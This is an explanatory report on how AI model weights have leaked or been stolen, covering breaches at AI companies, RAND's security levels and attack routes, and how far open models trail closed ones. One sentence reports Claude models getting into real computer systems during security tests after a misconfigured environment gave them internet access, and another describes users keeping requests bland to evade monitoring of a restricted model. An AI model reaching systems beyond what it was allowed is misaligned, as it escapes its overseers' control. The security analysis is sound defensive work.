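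Within a few days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. The leaked copy was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had helped Mistral trace the customer.

In early tests by users, the leaked model mostly matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's best open-weight model, and on one test it came second only to OpenAI's GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Such tests are a rough guide, and GPT-4 was already ten months old. Another user soon converted the files back to a higher-precision format, which made the model easier to train further but could not restore the detail that quantisation had removed.

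Mensch left a comment on the upload suggesting that the user "might consider attribution", and Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to take the model down. He described miqu as an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2 to get started quickly with a few customers, and said the company had made good progress since, so Mistral had little to gain from fighting the leak. Mensch did not say that Mistral would otherwise have published miqu, so the leak probably gave the public a model it would not have had. But Llama 2 was already free to download, and Mixtral was nearly as good as miqu.

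### Where the copies came from

| Model | Leaked | Size | Likely route | Developer's response | Without the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | A few GB | One of about 1,000 researchers | Public release as planned | Public about five days later |
| NovelAI's image model | October 2022 | Probably a few GB, like Stable Diffusion | Break-in at the company | Takedown notices | Probably closed |
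| LLaMA | March 2023 | 7 to 65 billion parameters | Someone with access to a researcher's download | Takedown notices | Successor public 4.5 months later |
| miqu | January 2024 | 70 billion parameters | Employee of a customer | Request for attribution | Probably closed |

Before Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and miqu leaked, each developer had let outsiders hold a complete copy and relied on them not to share it. A leak becomes more likely as more people hold a copy. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking the model, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 2% with ten people and about 86% with a thousand. This illustrates why the developers of Stable Diffusion and LLaMA would have struggled to protect them through careful vetting alone.

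Mistral had given miqu to only "a few selected customers", but it had not chosen those customers' employees. The risk of a leak depends on the number of people who can copy the files, which may be far larger than the number of companies that sign an agreement.

NovelAI fits less well because it was a closed developer that sold access through its own servers. Anlatan told GitHub in a notice that the original of its stolen server code was in a private repository, which suggests that the hackers reached the company's ordinary code storage. Zhang and colleagues mention only an attack on the server. Neither account establishes whether the weights came from the machines that were answering customers' requests. NovelAI was also a small company that had launched its image generator three days earlier, and its security may have been very different from OpenAI's or Google's.

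The record supports the claim that weights have leaked when they were widely distributed or modestly secured, and not from the serving systems of the leading closed developers. It is weaker evidence that those developers are safe from leaks. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each run a 5% risk of a public leak every year from 2022 to 2025, which most people would consider unacceptable, the chance of no leak from any of them would still have been about 54%.

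The leading developers also keep copies of their weights outside the servers that handle customer requests. Their researchers need weights for experiments, and some of their models run in hosting partners' data centres. Any of these copies could leak much as miqu or NovelAI's model did, even if nobody broke into the serving systems.

The four models also show how much the value of a leak depends on what is already public. NovelAI's model was a retrained Stable Diffusion, and miqu was a retrained Llama 2. Both leaks exposed the developer's additional training, but most of the cost had gone into the original model, which anyone could already download. Leaking a frontier model that a company had built from scratch and never published would be different, and none of these cases shows what would follow.

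### How many leaks and how many thefts

RAND counts one or two irreversible leaks and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed thefts, but these figures measure different things.

RAND counted models that were among the most capable of their time and whose weights had become permanently public, regardless of how they got out. The study cites news reports about LLaMA and miqu but does not specify which of them is the arguable one, and either could be doubted. Nevo called LLaMA a frontier model "or close to" one, while miqu was an older model that approached GPT-4 only on some tests. Stable Diffusion and NovelAI's model fall outside the study, which focused on large language models and similar systems that also handle images or other data.

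Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that closed weights could become accessible through "theft or leakage", treating the two as separate. The people who passed on LLaMA and miqu apparently started with copies that Meta and Mistral had supplied, so both cases count as leaks rather than thefts.

The NovelAI leak is harder to reconcile with a count of zero. Hackers took the weights from a company that had not shared them, which is theft by any ordinary definition. The case is also well documented, since Anlatan swore in its notice to GitHub that the leaked material belonged to it. The best explanation is that Bengio and colleagues were writing about general-purpose AI. Their passage on weight security describes closed models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, whereas NovelAI's model generated anime pictures and was built on freely available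 weights. Their statement holds for the models they were describing, but not for all AI models.

| What is counted | Known cases |
|---|---|
| Public leaks of any AI model's weights | At least four |
| Leaks of a language model near the frontier of its time | One or two (LLaMA and, arguably, miqu) |
| Documented thefts of any AI model's weights | At least one (NovelAI) |
| Confirmed thefts of a leading general-purpose model's weights, to December 2025 | None |

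These figures are minimums, because small models may leak without press coverage, and people may not record a leak when the developer publishes the same model a day later.

Several incidents in 2026 do not add to the count of leaked models, because the reports do not describe anyone obtaining weights. In April, a handful of people in a private online chat group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model with help from a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor (Fortune, 2026). They used the model where it was hosted. The Claude Code leak a month earlier consisted of about 500,000 lines of source code.

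Anthropic also accused Chinese companies of using networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) calls this "model theft" in its headline, but the accusation concerns distillation. Counting thefts from headlines alone will therefore give a higher number than Bengio and colleagues found, even though no additional model weights leaked.

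## Breaches at AI companies that exposed code, documents or access

Between 2022 and 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each lost control of material they had strong commercial reasons to protect, including source code, chip designs and staff discussions. In one case, outsiders used a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected companies. No public report describes anyone obtaining weights in these incidents.

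### Anthropic's unpublished files (March 2026)

In March 2026, Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search for and download them. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one of them was a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had each found the material. Anthropic closed off the files on 26 March, after Fortune magazine told the company about them.

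Anthropic left thousands of files publicly accessible because nobody had changed a default setting in the off-the-shelf content management system it used for its blog. The system, which staff use to write and publish web pages, gave every uploaded image or document a public address unless the user chose to keep it private. Anthropic blamed "human error", but the same carelessness would have done no harm if the system had kept files private by default.

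Most of the files were unused banners and logos from old posts. A few were clearly internal, such as a PDF about a private retreat for European chief executives and a file whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The draft post was more valuable because it described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out a plan to give defenders early access.

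A blog's publishing system doesn't need access to model weights, and the reports don't connect this one to the machines that store them. The draft could still have interested someone looking to steal weights, because it revealed twelve days before the official announcement that Anthropic had finished training a model with unusual hacking ability.

### The Claude Code source (March 2026)

On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Customers install the program from a public registry, which normally carries only the finished version. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update included a file meant for internal debugging. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage with the full source code, about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. The programmer Chaofan Shou quickly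 noticed, and a post on X that claimed to link to the code drew more than 30 million views.

Two controls seem to have failed. The debugging file should have been left out of the update, and outsiders should not have been able to get the archive from storage. Anthropic's public explanation covered the first failure. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that releasing an update involved "a few manual steps" and that staff had done one of them incorrectly (Bloomberg, *Claude Code leak*, 2026). Paz thought that someone had taken a shortcut that bypassed the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied this (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, 2026).

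Anthropic had made a similar mistake in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its source. The company took the code down, but thirteen months later the release process still depended on a person remembering a step. Cherny said that nobody lost their job over the second leak and that the remedy was more automation, with Claude checking the results.

The leaked code was the "harness", the software around the model that tells it how to use other tools and applies some of its guardrails. Competitors could learn a good deal from it about Claude Code, a product with annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion. They could also see features that Anthropic had built but not released, including an always-on agent called Kairos. The security company Tanium warned that attackers would study how the tool handled a user's files and where its guardrails were.

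The leak would have threatened the weights most directly if the code had contained passwords or digital keys, which could let an outsider into Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic said it contained none. Paz worried about a less direct risk, that details of the company's internal interfaces could help skilled attackers understand how it deploys its models.

Anthropic then sent GitHub copyright notices, and GitHub took down thousands of copies. The notices affected more projects than Anthropic had intended, and it scaled them back. Meanwhile a student, Sigrid Jin, published a recreated version called "Claw Code", which other users copied almost 100,000 times, according to Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language*. Copyright protects a program's text but generally not the ideas behind it, so a developer has a weaker claim against a rewrite than against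 a direct copy.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview (April 2026)

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws in their software before models with similar abilities became widely available. A handful of people in a private Discord group reportedly began using the model the same day, according to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*.

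One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to the company's services. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the group found the model by guessing its web address. The group based its guess on how Anthropic had named earlier models, which it knew because hackers had stolen that information from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models.

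Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, a free program that Mercor used and that one hacking group had compromised. A second group, Lapsus$, then used LiteLLM to enter Mercor and allegedly took about 4 TB of data. Lapsus$ is also the name behind the 2022 thefts from Nvidia and Microsoft. Even if Anthropic's own servers had been perfectly secure, it could still have been exposed through LiteLLM, Mercor and the contractor.

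The group had access for at least two weeks. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April and said that the group could still use the model. The next day, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. It had found no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic does not appear to have published the date the access ended or any later findings.

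The group reportedly gave Mythos only simple tasks, such as building websites, and avoided questions about cybersecurity so that Anthropic would not notice. Bloomberg attributed this to a person familiar with the matter, and only Anthropic's logs could confirm it. If it is true, monitoring for dangerous requests would probably have missed the group, and Anthropic would have had to detect that the users were unauthorized.

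David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, thought the incident "was bound to happen" because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). His reasoning fits the LLaMA and miqu leaks, which came through authorised recipients, better than the Mythos case. The Mythos group came in through a contractor that worked for Anthropic and apparently not through one of the 40 companies, so a shorter list of customers would not have kept it out.

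Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, since a random online forum had managed to. He gave no evidence. The group depended on one member's job, and a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit a contractor or find another way in. States do recruit insiders, so his suspicion is reasonable, but the Discord group's success does not confirm it.

This incident brought outsiders closer to a restricted model than any other at the leading companies. They could use Mythos and keep its answers, but no report suggests that they gained access to the weights on the machines running it.

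On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfigured third-party test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security.

### Intrusions at OpenAI and Suno

In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. Its sources said the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. How the intruder got in is still not public.

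OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the intrusion in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners and was acting alone, without ties to a foreign government. Even if they were right on both points, the stolen discussions could still be harmful, for instance if they covered the architecture of OpenAI's models.

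Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* that security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to get into one of OpenAI's GitHub repositories in September 2026. The weights of a frontier model are unlikely to be in a GitHub repository, since GitHub blocks ordinary files larger than 100 MB. But private code often shows how a company's systems fit together, and programmers sometimes leave keys in it. NovelAI lost both private code and weights in a single attack.

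The music generator Suno resembles NovelAI more than OpenAI does, because it is smaller and sells a single kind of output. A hacker broke into Suno and exposed source code and some customer data, according to OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach*, a machine-written summary of news coverage. The breach also revealed that Suno had copied millions of songs and lyrics from services such as YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius to train its model. Suno was already facing lawsuits over its training data, so this may have hurt it more than the loss of the code. The summary mentions no weights and does not explain how the hacker got in, so it is hard to judge how close the hacker came to the model.

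### Insiders at Google and xAI

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files, over 2,000 pages, from Google's network to his personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors said in the original indictment that pasting text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and saving the notes as PDFs had helped him avoid immediate detection.

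During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. The company wrote in one document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that prosecutors also said an intern had used Ding's Google badge while Ding was in China, to make it seem he was at the office. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

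A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which required proof that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He found insufficient evidence of this but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

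Chhabria called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort". On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). William Genovese had received two years for selling Windows source code that other people were giving away. The comparison is rough because judges weigh many factors in sentencing, but Ding's punishment may not deter an engineer who hopes to start a company using stolen designs.

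The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. It accused one of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, of providing Zhisuan's early funding. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

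Ding needed access to Google's confidential files to do his job. He remained an employee for about 19 months after his first uploads, so whatever monitoring Google had did not stop him in time. The Justice Department's description of the stolen secrets does not include weights. Ding took designs for the machines that train and run models, which would help a company with money and engineers build its own models.

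Weights would have been harder to take in the same way, mainly because of their size. Two thousand pages of plain text come to about 6 MB, at 3,000 characters a page. A 1 TB model is more than 150,000 times larger. To copy it over the same eleven months, an insider would have to move about 3 GB a day. A company that watched for large transfers could notice that, but many engineers who work with data move that much for legitimate reasons.

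In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of a similar theft. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, to a personal system after accepting a job at OpenAI, and had then tried to hide what he had done. If the allegations are true, then like Ding, he used access his employer had given him to copy files shortly before leaving for a competitor.

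### What the incidents imply about the weights

Anthropic's two mistakes in March are weak evidence about how often weights might leak. The company presumably guards its weights much more carefully than its draft blog posts. It also sends Claude Code to customers' computers and updates it often, and each release could include the wrong file. By contrast, nobody has a routine reason to publish anything from where a closed model's weights are stored.

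The cases involving Mythos and Ding are more relevant, because developers also rely on hosting partners and their own engineers to handle weights. A trusted employee or someone using a contractor's login could get to a model as easily as to a document, unless the developer protects the two differently. The open archive behind the Claude Code leak is also relevant, because companies commonly keep large files, including weights, in cloud storage.

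Most of the evidence that intruders did not reach the weights comes from the companies or people close to them. One day after the Mythos story broke, Anthropic reported that its own systems were unharmed, almost certainly before it had finished investigating. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year, and might also have kept a more serious one secret.

Outsiders are also more likely to notice a mistake than an intrusion. Strangers found Anthropic's files and source code because both were on the open internet. The known incidents therefore probably overrepresent mistakes relative to thefts.

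Small breaches can also make later ones easier. The Discord group found Mythos partly because of information hackers had taken from Mercor. Staff discussions, hardware designs and source code could similarly help someone plan an attack on a developer. There is no public evidence that anyone has used material from these breaches to try to steal weights.

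## Expert assessments of whether frontier weights can be stolen

No public case shows how an attack on a leading developer's weights would go, so estimates of the risk depend mainly on expert judgement. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study led by Sella Nevo, is the fullest collection of that judgement. Security reviewers and journalists still use its five-level scale to describe how well an AI company protects its models.

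The study broadly concluded that developers could use known methods to keep out amateurs and most criminals, but that none could yet reliably keep out the most capable states.

### How RAND collected the estimates

Nevo's team worked on the study for more than a year and interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four had previously worked at one. The others were six government security specialists, six security experts from industry and two specialists in insider threats. More than half therefore had ties to frontier AI companies. They knew the companies' systems well, but they may also have had reasons to make those systems sound safer or to argue for larger security budgets.

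From these interviews and several hundred written sources, the team compiled 38 routes by which an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. It included a route if it found a successful real-world example, if several experts vouched for secret examples, or if most of those who commented thought the attack was new but likely. The experts then rated each route's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of five classes of attacker. When it announced the study, RAND (2024) said, for example, that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance.

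The scores are rough averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the team discarded opinions that known attacks contradicted. Each score is also only an estimate of how likely a single operation is to complete one useful step towards the weights at an average technology company with basic security. Stealing a model from OpenAI would probably take several such steps against better defences, which lowers the chance of success, though a determined state can raise it by trying many times. The scores therefore do not convert directly into a probability that a frontier model will be stolen.

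### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND sorted attackers into classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. For each class, it defined a security level that a developer reaches when it can probably stop those attackers.

| Attacker class | Typical operation | Examples | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
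| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual criminals looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Most foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

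The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. RAND defined SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. SL3 requires two independent layers of protection around the weights, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight.

RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either takes about the same resources. An employee may know little about hacking but starts with access that a syndicate would have to gain. A developer that stops at SL2 has therefore not prepared for threats from its own staff, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks at that level.

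### Nine categories of attack

| Category | Routes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws to make a computer obey the attacker |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Obtaining and using someone else's passwords or keys |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Defeating the system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a way around it, such as a less secure copy of the weights |
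| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting machine-learning software, or imitating a model from its outputs |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a supplier, a vendor or borrowed code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion and planted employees |

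RAND counted distillation among the AI-specific routes, although it does not produce a copy of the weights.

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, because a company can fix every flaw in its software and still lose a model to an employee who takes a bribe. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already span several of these categories, including misconfigured storage, a contractor's access and an engineer who copied files.

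For eight of the 38 routes, the experts gave amateurs, professional hackers and criminal syndicates the lowest score but thought states could succeed. RAND warned that companies may overlook these eight because they never encounter them when defending against ordinary criminals. Criminals or insiders presumably had a realistic chance with most of the other thirty, so preparing only for spies would also be a mistake.

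### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals, whose attacks companies see and study every year. They also agreed that insiders were a serious risk. They disagreed about states. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others claimed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nevo argued that known attacks had already shown that standard industry practice is not enough. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. The group then chose more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and went unnoticed for about 14 months. But Nevo also said that states had wanted some secrets and never got them, so good security can work even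 against states.

RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still describes protecting weights from top-tier attackers as one of the hardest problems in the field.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should be able to read the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. RAND suspected that its assessments, if anything, underestimated states' capabilities. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone who relies on published cases will underestimate what states can do.

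### How secure the companies are now

In 2024, RAND listed seven measures that AI companies should adopt first, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. It found that none was widely used, although companies could adopt all of them within a year.

Bengio and colleagues reported that by early 2026 some developers had committed to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. They thought companies could close some security gaps quickly but would probably need years to secure their facilities and hardware supply chains.

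RAND later studied how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts and listed 44 routes of attack in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They did not rate any company, but thought that most frontier developers might already have the basic protections of the lowest security levels. The two highest levels might require government help. The experts considered several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, because these depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

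Insights are also harder to guard than weights. A researcher can give away an important technique in a short conversation, but has to move a very large file to give away a model.

The Financial Times published the most direct assessment of the leading companies on 4 December 2026. It reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, according to a summary in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). The newspaper relied on two unnamed people for the ratings, and Reuters could not confirm them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

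Two former US officials said on the record that OpenAI and Anthropic were falling short on security. Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said they "could do a lot more". Neuberger had contributed to RAND's 2024 study, so her view is not entirely independent of it.

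Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic has since postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. OpenAI told the Financial Times that security was a priority and that it used several layers of protection.

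News reports may have been slightly generous in taking the ratings to mean that the two companies can stop criminals but not states. A developer at SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, so a company just below that level may be vulnerable to them too. Still, SL3 includes several measures that RAND found missing in 2024, so if the ratings are right, both companies have probably improved.

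### Could a thief use the weights?

The size of weight files is an obstacle to theft only if the developer monitors or limits what leaves its network. Size is the most common practical objection to the idea that weights can be stolen, and RAND assumed that large files make theft easier to notice or prevent. But at one gigabit per second, the 1.56 TB Kimi K3 download takes about three and a half hours. A thief could also spread the copying over months so that no single day's transfer stood out.

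A thief also needs chips to run the model. Renting eight suitable GPUs for a year of continuous use would cost roughly $385,000 at November 2026 prices. A frontier model might need more than eight, but a criminal syndicate with OC3's million-dollar budget could afford to run one copy, and a state could run many. Serving millions of customers would be harder. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee doubts that a country like Russia could undercut OpenAI with OpenAI's own model, because it lacks the hardware and the economies of scale.

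A thief might also lack the model's architecture and the code to run it. Nevo accepted that a thief cannot always work out the full architecture from the weights, but he called such gaps "fairly small potatoes" next to the cost of training a model. Banerjee added that anyone who reaches the weights has probably taken many of the company's technical secrets on the way. The gaps would be a much bigger obstacle for someone who found only the weights on a download site.

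### Would a thief gain much?

Banerjee sees little profit in selling access to a stolen model, and thinks a rival developer would learn little from the weights alone about how to build the next one. A thief might sell the copy to another government for $100 million or more, but the price would fall if open-weight models were only a few months behind. The stolen model would also become outdated, so someone who wants to stay at the frontier would have to keep stealing, probably against tighter security each time.

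How much these points matter depends on the thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that stolen weights give the thief a capability immediately, whereas a stolen training technique can improve every model the thief trains later. But a technique is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to train a model. A large rival developer might therefore prefer the technique, while a group that could never train a frontier model would want the weights.

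Nevo was most worried about people using a stolen model to cause serious harm, which they could still do even if the developer had a better model a few months later. A spy agency might also want a capability that no public model offers. According to Gupta, US officials disclosed in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards. If the companies' models can do this themselves, a foreign spy agency has a strong reason to want a copy, since neither company would knowingly help it break encryption.

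Unreleased models may be the most valuable. Banerjee argues that a lagging country could use one to speed up its own AI research. But according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), outsiders would probably find an unreleased model no easier to steal than a publicly available one, and possibly harder.

The strongest economic objection is that distillation is cheaper than stealing weights. Foreign developers may be using it to build models with similar abilities at a fraction of the cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Some buy records of other people's conversations with the original models, which makes the practice hard to stop. In a memo reported by TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'*, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly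 in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

Distillation is probably the better choice for a company that wants a competitive product. It carries less legal and diplomatic risk than breaking into a data centre. But nobody can distil a model they cannot query, and a distilled model only approximates the original. The developer's filters can also keep the most dangerous answers out of the training data.

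The reported scale of distillation is mild evidence that the companies doing it do not have the weights, since having them would reduce the need for the outputs. It is weaker evidence about intelligence services, which may not share any weights they steal with commercial developers.

### Secret copies and public ones

A state that stole a frontier model would have good reasons to keep quiet. Publishing the weights would give its rivals the same capability. It would also reveal the theft, which could harm the state's diplomatic relations and would prompt the developer to tighten its security. Banerjee also points out that a developer could train a secret passphrase into a model and use it to recognise a stolen copy online.

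Other people would want to publish the weights. An activist might do so in the belief that everyone should have access to the model, and a criminal group might do so after a developer refused to pay a ransom, much as Lapsus$ published files from companies that did not meet its demands. Banerjee considers activists unlikely to succeed because they are less capable than states, but he seems to be thinking of outsiders. An employee who shares the activists' views may already have access, and people with authorised access were the likely source of three of the four known leaks of model weights.

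Secret theft and a public leak also have different consequences. A government or group with a secret copy may use it for spying or cyberattacks but has little reason to help ordinary criminals. Only a public leak would have effects comparable to those of an open release, so an estimate of the likelihood of theft does not establish how likely the public is to get a frontier model.

A stolen copy that is kept secret can still become public later. The NSA kept its EternalBlue exploit secret for more than five years before the Shadow Brokers published it. Each theft also puts the model in the hands of another organisation, where it could leak through employees or computers, and the original developer cannot control how well that organisation protects it.

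### What past leaks can and cannot show

The known leaks of AI models are a poor sample for predicting whether frontier models will leak, though people sometimes use them that way. LLaMA and miqu were barely guarded, and Nevo said that neither leak was the kind of event his study was about. A leak rate calculated from these cases would overstate how often well-guarded models leak through carelessness.

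On the other hand, the record can understate the risk, because a secret theft, unlike a public leak, enters it only if the victim notices and someone reveals it. In 2025, the consultancy Gladstone AI said it had learned of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the intruders stole intellectual property, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. Gladstone did not name the company, and TIME's account does not indicate that the thieves took weights. Still, the case suggests that serious thefts can be missing from public counts.

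The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has occurred. If one in four secret thefts eventually becomes public, and two had happened, there would be a 56% chance (0.75 × 0.75) that the public knew of neither. The one-in-four figure is illustrative, but many of RAND's experts thought the true proportion for advanced state attacks was low.

Past targets were also less valuable. No state had much reason to spend $10 million stealing LLaMA, since Meta gave it to researchers who applied. A frontier model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, or that can find serious software flaws, attracts attackers who had no interest in earlier models.

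A better comparison would be other valuable, well-guarded secrets. RAND lists severe breaches at several US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme, all of which had invested heavily in security. This list has a bias of its own, because successful defences rarely make the news. It shows that capable attackers sometimes breach well-defended organisations, but not how often such attackers fail.

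### How small risks add up

A theft from at least one of several companies may be likely even if a theft from any one of them is unlikely. Suppose that each of five companies has a 5% chance of having a frontier model stolen in any given year, and that these events are independent. The chance that all five avoid theft for three years is 0.95^(5×3), or about 46%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 54%.

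The 5% is an illustrative figure, not an expert estimate, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Yearly risk at each of five companies | At least one theft in three years | At least one theft in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 39% |
| 5% | 54% | 92% |
| 10% | 79% | 99% |

The companies' risks are unlikely to be independent. They use some of the same chips, open-source software and suppliers, and a state that finds a way into one company may be able to use it against the others. If in any year either all five lost a model or none did, the chance of at least one theft in three years would fall from 54% to 14%, though any theft would affect all five. The actual chance is presumably between those two figures.

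Uncertainty about the yearly risk has a similar effect. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9% has an average estimate of 5%, but should put the three-year chance at about 45%. The risk will also change over time. Companies may improve their defences after the first theft becomes known, while better AI tools may help attackers find flaws faster.

The same arithmetic applies inside a single company. Nevo asked listeners to imagine a chief executive who is 98% confident that each of 50 employees is honest and lets all of them read the weights. If each employee's honesty is independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one would steal the model. Nevo doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees they can trust that much.

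## How far openly available models trail closed ones

A leaked frontier model gives the public something new only until someone openly releases an equally capable model. The capability lag, the time it takes open-weight models to match closed ones, is therefore a rough guide to how much a leak would add. In late 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models on general tests, but the open-weight model that was best at hacking was six or seven months behind on hacking tests.

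### How researchers measure the lag

The basic way to measure the lag is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model, then count the time from that closed model's release to the release of the open model's weights. Raschka (2026) applied this method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* to an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index puts models from different years on one scale.

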